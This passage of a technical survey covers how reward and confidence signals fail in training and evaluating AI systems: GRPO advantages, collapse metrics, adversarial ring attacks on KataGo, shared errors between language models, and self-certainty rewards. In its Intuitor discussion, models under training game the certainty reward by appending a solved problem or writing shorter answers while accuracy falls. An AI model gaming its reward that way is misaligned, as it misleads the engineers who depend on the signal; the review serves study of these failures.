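| Gaps only | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version that ranked best within prompts selected the worst set, so choosing a reward model by pairwise accuracy would have been a mistake here. The differences between versions are small compared with the gain over random selection, which gives 2.85. Most of the useful level information was apparently available without the extra target. In a separate experiment on pairs, training on full ratings beat Bradley-Terry training by 0.18 points and ranked pairs about as well.

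The ratings need to be real, though, rather than converted from preferences. One of Sun and colleagues' methods labels each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, then trains an ordinary classifier. These classifiers were often better than Bradley-Terry models at best-of-N, particularly with noisy labels. But when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, one is labeled 1 however bad both are, so the labels average 0.5 for every prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on such labels, the kept responses had an average rating of 3.05, compared with 3.22 for real ratings.

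The main argument against ratings is that people use scales differently, but they may agree more easily on coarse categories. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and annotators label some responses "bad" (1–3), "normal" (4–6) or "good" (7–9). Even before training on these labels, the model generally scored 100 clearly good responses above 5 and 100 clearly bad ones below 5. This is more evidence of information about absolute quality that the preference pairs didn't supply, perhaps because the underlying language model already associated high numbers with good ratings. Adding the labels pushed the two groups toward opposite ends of the scale.

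The benefit was smaller on harder material. In a role-playing test with 5 to 10 responses per question, the top-scored response was better than "bad" 54.3% of the time with a Bradley-Terry model and 59.3% with the quality labels. A response chosen at random would have been better than "bad" 31.3% of the time. In some of the remaining failures, every response may have been bad, and the right result would have been a low score for even the top response. The test doesn't distinguish these cases from those where a better response was available but wasn't scored highest.

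A refusal can also serve as the reference point, without any change to the loss. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes responses that decline to answer among the candidates. Its preference rule ranks declining above any attempt if the supplied legal documents don't contain the answer, and below any attempt, even a wrong one, if they do. An engineer could then compare the best draft's score with the score of a refusal to the same prompt, and c(x) would cancel. But a draft that outscores the refusal may still be wrong, because its higher score suggests only that the documents contain the answer.

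## Relative scores in reinforcement learning

A program that marks answers to mathematics problems can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Those numbers mean the same thing on every problem, unlike the scores of a reward model trained on pairs. But a popular training method for language models subtracts a group average from either kind of reward, so the result shows only how an answer compares with other answers to the same problem.

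### How GRPO computes an advantage

The method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods usually take the baseline from a second network, called a critic. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead. For each problem, a training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers, typically 4 to 16.
2. A checking program or a reward model gives each answer a reward.
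3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A tiny constant, ε, prevents division by zero: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).
4. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how far it can push each probability.

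Suppose answers earn up to 10 points and the pass mark is 6. One group of four answers fails completely and another passes completely:

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Reward minus mean | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 2 | −1, −1, 0, +2 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, +1.63 |
| All pass | 7, 7, 8, 10 | 8 | −1, −1, 0, +2 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, +1.63 |

The way advantages are calculated removes the 6-point difference between the groups. An answer with an advantage of +2 can be perfect or can have missed the pass mark by 2 points.

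The advantages keep much more of the information when every reward is either 0 or 1. If one answer in eight is right, it gets 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 before the division, and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If seven are right, they get +0.125 each and the wrong one gets −0.875. Anyone who can see all eight advantages can work out how many answers were right, unless all were right or all were wrong, since every advantage is zero in both cases.

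### Positive scores for failed answers

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *CoRPO* that GRPO can reinforce failures. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, to coding or mathematics problems. The model rated each solution from −2 (surely wrong) to 2 (surely right). It earned 0.5 or 1 for favouring the right solution and −1 or −2 otherwise, so a negative reward meant a failed judgment.

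In one case, the model rated the right solution −1 and the wrong one 1, which earned a reward of −1. Other attempts in the group did worse and the mean reward was −1.125, so this failed judgment had an advantage of +0.125 and the update made it more likely. In a batch from early in training, 18% of attempts failed but still had a positive advantage.

Their remedy, correctness-relative policy optimization (CoRPO), stops the baseline from falling below the pass mark:

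baseline = max(pass mark, group mean)

In the example with a pass mark of 6, the failing group's baseline rises from 2 to 6, and its advantages become −5, −5, −4 and −2. The passing group keeps its baseline of 8. Every answer with a positive advantage has now passed, but a passing answer can still have a negative advantage, like the two that scored 7 and get −1.

Garg and colleagues tested each model on the subject it had trained on and on the other one. These are the average percentages of correct judgments over 16 attempts per problem:

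| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO lost about 1.5 points on the familiar subject both times, and gained 1.5 and 0.2 points on the unfamiliar one. The researchers describe this as consistently better generalization, which overstates a difference of 0.2. CoRPO was also slower to learn hard coding problems. Halfway through training, it solved 75.6% of them in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, although the two methods finished within a point of each other.

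Rewarding the best failure may not be a mistake. A model that can only score 1 or 2 has to reach 4 before it can reach 6, and GRPO pushes it in that direction. CoRPO keeps part of this push, because the answer that scored 4 gets the smallest penalty. The case for the clipped baseline is strongest where correctness is a matter of fact and partial credit is unreliable, as it is when a language model awards the points.

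Clipping also provides a useful measure, the share of attempts in groups whose mean is above the pass mark. This share rose from about 30% early in training to about 80% by the end. Unlike GRPO's advantages, which don't necessarily rise with competence, this share does.

### When every answer gets the same reward

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters train on mathematics. With eight answers per problem, 28% to 45% of groups collapsed this way. The researchers note that ordinary loss and accuracy curves can look stable while it happens.

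One proposed warning signal is the share of collapsed groups. Across 245 training setups, the share during the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. Each additional 10 percentage points of collapsed groups was associated with final accuracy about 3 points lower. But the setups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which can affect both the share of collapsed groups and final accuracy.

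The collapse rate also has the fault it is supposed to expose, because it counts entirely wrong and entirely correct groups together. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate was 40%, with 24.8% of groups entirely wrong and 15.2% entirely correct. The rate would have been the same if all of those groups had been entirely correct. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, a 2026 study of agents that operate phone apps, advantages also gathered near zero during training, but mostly in groups with a mean reward close to 1, so the shrinking advantages were largely a sign of success.

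Counting all-wrong groups separately gives a much clearer signal. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. They divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores, and found a correlation of −0.86 between this relative score and the share of problems where every attempt was wrong. A weaker model fails every attempt at more problems, so the two numbers partly measure the same thing, and the correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups caused the lower scores.

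Their remedy first gives all-wrong problems extra attempts, stopping as soon as one succeeds. For groups that are still uniform, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when calculating the baseline:

baseline = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

A group of eight wrong answers now has a baseline of 0.1, and a group of eight right ones has a baseline of 0.9. Before scaling, each wrong answer gets −0.1 and each right one +0.1, so the sign again shows whether the group failed. Like a failure option, the imaginary answers provide a comparison with something outside the group. The full method, which also discards many surplus wrong answers, cut training computation by about 48%, with test scores equal to or slightly better than GRPO's.

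He and colleagues instead add artificial rewards to uniform groups, slightly above zero for all-wrong groups and below one for all-right groups. This reduced collapse to between 11% and 18% and raised average accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points over GRPO. But GRPO was a weak baseline. On grade-school mathematics, five of the six models did worse after training with the artificial rewards than before any training.

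Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested a simpler version in *Save Your Saturated Data*, using saturated groups, in which every answer is right. They trained models only on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Adding three artificial scores of zero to such a group lowers its mean from 1 to 0.73 and gives every right answer an advantage of +0.58. With this change, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.93 to 30.70 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but fell from 38.74 to 35.87 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model did worse than with plain GRPO for every number of zeros they tried.

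The zeros make the advantages larger without showing which right answer is better. Asking the model to write wrong solutions and including two of them in each group helped both models, raising their averages to 31.53 and 41.22. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution made both models worse than plain GRPO. The contrast used in training therefore has to come from a realistic failure, though artificial zeros would be enough for monitoring to distinguish a group whose answers are all right from one whose answers are all wrong.

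### Reading the training curves

The advantage in GRPO is designed to determine which answers to make more likely, not to measure skill, and a comparison within the group often suits that purpose. The group's mean reward does contain information about skill, and an engineer can record it at every step before subtracting it.

This reply is correct, and the fault lies in the choice of curve rather than in the algorithm. The average advantage is zero in every group by construction, so plotting it shows nothing about progress. The average size of the advantages is little better. With 0-or-1 rewards and no division by the spread, it is 0.22 whether one answer in eight is right or seven are. With the division, the average squared advantage is almost exactly 1 in every mixed group and 0 in every uniform one. Plotting it therefore shows what share of groups were mixed, but not whether the rest were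 all right or all wrong.

Mean reward can also mislead if the engineer calculates it without the uniform groups, which some variants of GRPO discard to save computation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate over all groups, but that over mixed groups alone it is too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones.

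The distortion can be large. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of its groups of eight will contain no right answer. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 13%, more than six times the true figure. Every mixed group of eight has a success rate of at least 12.5%, and a problem that the model never solves never appears on the curve. Counting all-wrong and all-right groups separately in the log avoids this distortion.

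Raw mean reward is only as reliable as the reward itself. If the reward comes from a reward model trained on pairs, the mean includes that model's arbitrary additive constant. If the reward comes from the certainty of the model being trained, the mean can rise without any gain in accuracy. Mean reward can also fall while the model improves, because training has moved on to harder problems, so engineers need a fixed set of test problems with known answers as well.

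### Win rates between equals

In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself, and its win rate against them does not depend on its skill. If two identical copies take turns moving first and the game has no draws, each has a 50% chance of winning, whether they play like beginners or champions.

Engineers therefore compare new versions with old ones, usually through Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

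P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A version that beats its predecessor 64% of the time is rated 100 Elo points higher. Ten such steps add 1,000 points, whether the first version played at a beginner's or a master's level.

Games against outside opponents with known ratings can anchor the scale. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) did this for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, by linking it through a chain of other programs to games against top professionals. With a modest amount of search before each move, KataGo had an estimated rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human. The paper notes that this calculation assumes ratings are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C.

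The opponent they then trained violated that assumption. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, so the formula would give it a rating above 5,000. Yet a novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

Relative scores within a closed population can't reveal a weakness that all its members share unless one of them learns to exploit it. A human expert on the research team learned an attack on KataGo from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The same kind of attack also worked against several other leading Go programs, so ranking those programs against one another would not have revealed the weakness.

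### KataGo's estimate of its own chances

KataGo also has a signal that can show failure. Its network includes a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The developers trained it to predict the results of self-play games. It can output an estimate of 1%, and training penalized the network for predicting a win in games it lost. If the value head still misses a coming defeat, it has made an inaccurate estimate in a case where it could have output a low one.

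For their attack, first released in 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. In one game the team analysed in detail, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, but it lost.

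That early estimate was reasonable, since the attacker had opened badly and a strong human would also have been well ahead. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won. Its later estimates were the more serious fault. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

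An earlier attack tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing at a point where the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker the win. KataGo won only 3 of 250 such games (1.2%), yet after its last move in every game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attacker's own value head estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true rate of 98.8%. The position therefore contained enough information for a neural network to predict the result.

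The researchers suspect that KataGo's estimates failed because these games looked so different from its self-play games. A calibration test on self-play games would have missed the fault. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the ring attack when it examined ten million positions before each move, compared with the thousands it normally examines.

### Defences since then

The first defence, a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, completely defeated the passing attack. The researchers then trained a new opponent against the protected program and found the ring attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings. The original ring attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacking program won 47% of games against a protected version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

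Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later KataGo with much more of this training, along with two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo against a series of attackers for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They then trained fresh attackers against each program. These are the results when the programs examined 65,536 positions per move:

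| Defence | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

With less search, the first two defences lost 92% and 90% of their games. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid.

The nine-round program is another example of a closed population. It beat all nine of the attackers it had trained against, so judging by its own training records, the defence seemed to have worked. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the program's computation, still won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. That attacker won only 4% at 4,096 positions per move, so the defence did make attacks harder.

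Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same weakness never exploits it, so the system may learn a way of judging groups of stones that fails on rings. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents. Their experiments mostly measured wins rather than win estimates, but the program with the new network also misjudged ring positions on smaller boards. A defence could reduce losses while the value head still gives high win estimates in the games the program loses, so testers need to check the estimates separately.

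## Agreement and certainty as signs of correctness

Comparing samples from one language model won't reveal a mistake they all contain. Go programs that learn only from self-play have a similar problem. Even so, agreement between samples is one of the most common signs people use to decide whether an answer is right, and since 2025 researchers have also used a model's certainty as the reward for training it.

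### Three measures

Majority agreement is the agreement score of the most common answer, and taking that answer as the final one is known as self-consistency. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers, grouped by meaning:

H = −Σ p(g) · ln p(g)

where p(g) is the share of samples in group g. With ten samples, H can be as high as 2.30, when no two mean the same. Here are three possible sets of ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

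| Ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 2 Melbourne, 1 Perth, 1 Brisbane, 1 Hobart | 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 10 Sydney | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 Canberra | 1.0 | 0 |

The formulas for agreement and certainty use only the sizes of the groups of matching answers, so swapping the labels "Canberra" and "Sydney" changes neither score. Ten matching wrong answers therefore score the same as ten matching right ones, and no threshold on either measure can separate them. The ten wrong answers also score better than a scattered set whose most common answer is right.

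Self-certainty needs only one answer. At each position in the text, it measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary V the same probability. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over all positions:

self-certainty = average of [−(1/|V|) · Σ ln(|V| · p(v))]

If the vocabulary has four tokens, an even split of probability scores 0. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The score is the same whichever token gets the 0.97.

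### From agreement to correctness

The case for trusting agreement goes like this:

1. The question has one right answer, so two samples with different meanings can't both be right.
2. Disagreement therefore proves that at least one sample is wrong.
3. If all the samples agree, they are either all right or all wrong in the same way.
4. If errors are independent from one sample to the next, many samples will rarely all be wrong in the same way.
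5. Unanimous samples are therefore probably right.

The first premise fails for questions with several good answers, such as a request to name a US president. But the argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the weakest. Two models could both be right 80% of the time but make errors in different ways. Each sample from the first model has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the question, so ten samples would all be wrong on about one in ten million questions. The second model gives the right answer every time on 80% of questions and the same wrong answer every time on the other 20%, so its agreement is always 1.0 even though one in five of its answers is wrong.

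Taking more samples doesn't help with the second model. A hundred samples give a better estimate than ten of how much probability the model puts on each answer, but neither estimate is evidence that the most probable answer is true. Low agreement is a warning sign, at least on questions with one right answer, but high agreement can come from either knowledge or a consistent mistake.

### Errors that repeat

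In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make such mistakes. They took each model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token, and drew 15 random samples for the same question. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. If any sample differed, they counted it as an inconsistent error.

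Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for agreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. The exact counts depend on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low temperature (0.5), which makes samples more alike, and a higher one would probably make some of the self-consistent errors inconsistent.

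They then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. In one test set all the errors were self-consistent, and in the other all were inconsistent. Both sets mixed the errors with the same number of right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
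| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy largely follows from how the test was designed. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so a right answer could at best match them in agreement. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples and still did worse. Even the third detector, which can output "false", had trouble with these errors.

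Their remedy adds a second model that reads the first model's answer. A probe scores the second model's activations, and the method takes a weighted average of this score and the original probe's. On self-consistent errors, the combined score had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. Some of the gain probably comes from the second model having more knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the 7-billion-parameter version, the best weighting gave the smaller model's own probe zero weight. But 3-billion-parameter checkers also raised the AUROC, from 0.825 to 0.836 with another Qwen model and to 0.845 with a Llama model, so using a different model seems to help in itself.

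### Whether different models share mistakes

The remedy relies on the two models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. That figure may be low because the Llama model, which is five times larger, answered many of those questions correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this happens more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

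*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple choice makes such matches more likely because there are few wrong options to pick, which partly explains the high figure. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A smaller test, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared some wrong answers to difficult science questions, and that each model gave those answers consistently. There were only 12 questions that both models got wrong, so chance could explain the overlap.

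Choosing a checker from another model family is common advice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim depends on their error rates on false claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

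If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, that rises to 9.8%. Pairing models from different families, where the average correlation is 0.26, lowers it only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% helps far more, lowering it to 4.2% even with a correlation of 0.36.

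Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. When one kind of probe was used to read the models' verdicts, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. A larger panel may also add less information than its size suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, supplied only about as much independent information as two votes.

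They also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is below 72, and the other that it is above. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they both also accept the true claim. The check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four pairs, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. A model trained to be logically consistent could therefore pass this check while making just as many mistakes.

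### Certainty as a training reward

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback replaces an outside check of the answer with a signal from the model being trained. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as its only reward. The model writes several answers to a problem, and GRPO makes the ones with above-average self-certainty more likely. Neither the reward nor the group-relative advantage depends on the correct answer.

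The early results were impressive. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and compared Intuitor with GRPO using the correct answers. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Intuitor | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
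| Programming | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

After ten training steps, Intuitor scored higher than GRPO on both mathematics tests. Some of the gains look like a change in presentation more than in ability. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school mathematics, but before training it produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also found two ways to break the method. In one test, a frozen copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty. Around step 100, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. In the other, they dropped the group comparison and optimized self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They concluded that a scorer that changes along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation. Their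 own runs with such a scorer stayed stable, but later work found that it prevents exploitation only some of the time.

### Rising certainty and falling accuracy

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) tested self-certainty and two related rewards on several models. It proved that all three rewards push a model toward lower entropy, meaning less varied output, though the proofs for two of them rely on simplifying assumptions. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 training steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level.

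Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to about 500 competition problems helps explain the early rise.

| Training step | Answers in the wrong format | Right answers in the right format | Right answers in any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 3 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 2 | 261 | 261 |

Scores from a grader that requires the right format would have risen up to step 20, although the model was solving no more problems than before. (The paper gives 235 as the last total of right answers, but its breakdown adds up to 261.) Zhang and colleagues blame the later decline on overconfidence. As entropy fell, words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, became rarer. Only a model with extensive mathematical training kept improving.

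Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in programming when they tested four certainty rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor. With the best of the four rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 16.6% on a programming test at step 30, better than the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100 using real test cases. But scores then levelled off or fell with every certainty reward, and the score with self-certainty was down to 9.3% by step 200. The models had become more certain by giving shorter answers. Average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 for GRPO.

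Jin and colleagues also compared the certainty of right and wrong programs at step 105. Training on self-certainty had raised certainty for both and narrowed the gap between them, and the GRPO model was better at giving right programs higher certainty. Zhao and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics, where Intuitor's model separated right from wrong answers better than GRPO's did. The results may differ because of the subject, or because Intuitor's model had not yet collapsed. The damage from self-certainty training was hard to repair. Forty steps of GRPO brought a model from step 50 of that training to 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but a model from step 105 reached only 12.0%.

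The most extreme case comes from October 2026. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on test problems fell from 73.43% to zero. An engineer who could see only the reward would have thought training was going well. A Llama model also ended at zero. In another comparison in the same paper, Intuitor declined less, from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7% at the end.

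One of the failed answers shows how a model can become more certain and less accurate. The problem required the proper divisors of 284, the numbers below 284 that divide it exactly. Late in training, the model worked out that 284 / 2 = 142, but left 142 off its list and missed it again when it rechecked. The self-certainty of this answer was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the correct answer the model had given earlier.

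Lu and colleagues also built a small example in which the rise and the collapse both follow from the mathematics. A model chooses one of three first tokens, only one of which is right. The second token doesn't affect correctness, but its distribution is more concentrated after some first tokens than after others. This gives the three choices certainty bonuses of 0, 1 and 2, and the right choice has a bonus of 1. Training multiplies each starting probability by e^(bonus × θ), where θ grows during training, then rescales the results to sum to one.

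| θ | Wrong, bonus 0 | Right, bonus 1 | Wrong, bonus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At first, the right answer becomes more likely because it has a higher bonus than the common wrong one. The rare wrong answer has an even higher bonus, so it eventually dominates. Average self-certainty keeps rising while accuracy falls. Real training is much messier, but the example shows that an early gain in accuracy does not guarantee that the reward favours right answers.

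### When sharpening helps

Defenders of these rewards can argue that they work even if certainty doesn't measure truth. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the mechanism as sharpening, in which training strengthens the model's existing preferences. If a model usually leans toward the right answer, sharpening will make it give that answer more reliably, without labels. Zhao and colleagues also got good results by rewarding agreement. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for matching the most common answer in each group, it scored 82.0% on grade-school mathematics, close to the 82.6% from training on correct answers.

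The result of sharpening depends on which answer was already more probable. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Sharpening that raises both to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1 gives 0.84 and 0.16. With more sharpening, the first probability approaches 1.

| Share of questions where the right answer is the favourite | Accuracy before | After sharpening | With unlimited sharpening |
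|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 63% | 70% |
| 30% | 46% | 37% | 30% |

Certainty rises by the same amount in both rows. Even in the good case, accuracy can't go above 70%, the score a majority vote over many samples would get without any training.

The defence therefore holds only if the model already favours the right answer on most of the training questions. That explains why internal rewards can work for a model with a strong mathematical background, and why Intuitor did nothing for a base Llama model whose accuracy on MATH was close to zero. The model must also stay more certain of right answers than wrong ones during training, and must not find an easier way to raise its certainty, such as writing less. These conditions tend to break down, so training has to stop before they do. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that every method it tested eventually collapsed,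 whatever the settings, but it still recommends internal rewards for test-time training, where a model briefly trains on the questions it is about to answer. Jin and colleagues found that collapse still happened in that setting, but later.

An engineer can't tell from a system's certainty whether any of these conditions holds, and so needs some questions with known answers. Intuitor trains without labels, but Lu and colleagues still used such questions to pick its best checkpoint, and so to decide when to stop training, before comparing it with other methods. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration, shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

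Lu and colleagues' method is meant to keep the reward useful for longer. It sorts the tokens of each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer is rewarded only if it beats at least three quarters of the others, winning on at least eight levels each time. Answers shorter than 550 tokens don't count, which removes the incentive to write very little. Qwen3-1.7B's average over 12 benchmarks rose from 39.18% to 45.29% by the end of training, compared with 43.46% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint. However, the reward still compares the model's answers only with one another, and the training runs lasted 115 steps, too few to rule out a later collapse.

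## What language models say about their own ability

A cat-and-dog classifier has no label for "neither", but a language model can write "I can't do this", so its output format allows it to indicate its own incompetence. Its statements about its ability may still fail to show that incompetence if they depend only on how hard a question looks, and not on whether this particular model can answer it.

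If a strong model and a weak one both express high confidence on easy-looking questions and low confidence on hard-looking ones, their statements can't show which model is better. Both would lack what Moran and Whiting call individuated metacognition, the ability to make a model-specific judgment, before attempting a question, of whether the model will succeed on it.

### A shared scale of difficulty

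Moran and Whiting tested 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, exam subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics, with 421 to 1,000 questions each. For each question, the model gave a brief reason and then a yes or no on whether it could answer correctly without help that the researchers had withheld, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution.

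Two models can judge difficulty the same way and still give quite different answers. Suppose ten questions run from easiest to hardest, and one model says yes to the first eight while another says yes only to the first three. They disagree on half the questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33. But in every disagreement the first model says yes and the second says no, because the second just has a stricter threshold.

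Tetrachoric correlation allows for different thresholds. It assumes that each model has a hidden score for how easy a question seems and answers yes when the score passes that model's threshold. It then estimates how closely two models' hidden scores correlate. In the ten-question example, the estimate would be 1. Factor analysis looks for a few common scales that could explain these correlations across all pairs of models.

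On the general-knowledge questions, taken from the SQuAD benchmark, a single scale accounted for 55% of the variation in the hidden scores. The figure was 48% on the exam questions and 36% on the legal questions, where a second scale accounted for 31%. The mathematics and programming data didn't fit the method's assumption that hidden scores follow a bell curve, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

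The shared scale was also a poor guide to which questions were hard. On general knowledge, its correlation with the main scale of performance was 0.59. Leaving out questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, failed, said yes or said no reduced this to 0.23. On olympiad mathematics, the same exclusion reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.08.

### When two models disagree

Pairwise calibration is a more direct test of individuated metacognition. For each question, Moran and Whiting took the difference between two models' confidence and the difference between their results. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well the two differences agreed across all questions. τ is positive if a model does relatively better on the questions where it is the more confident of the two, and zero if the differences are unrelated.

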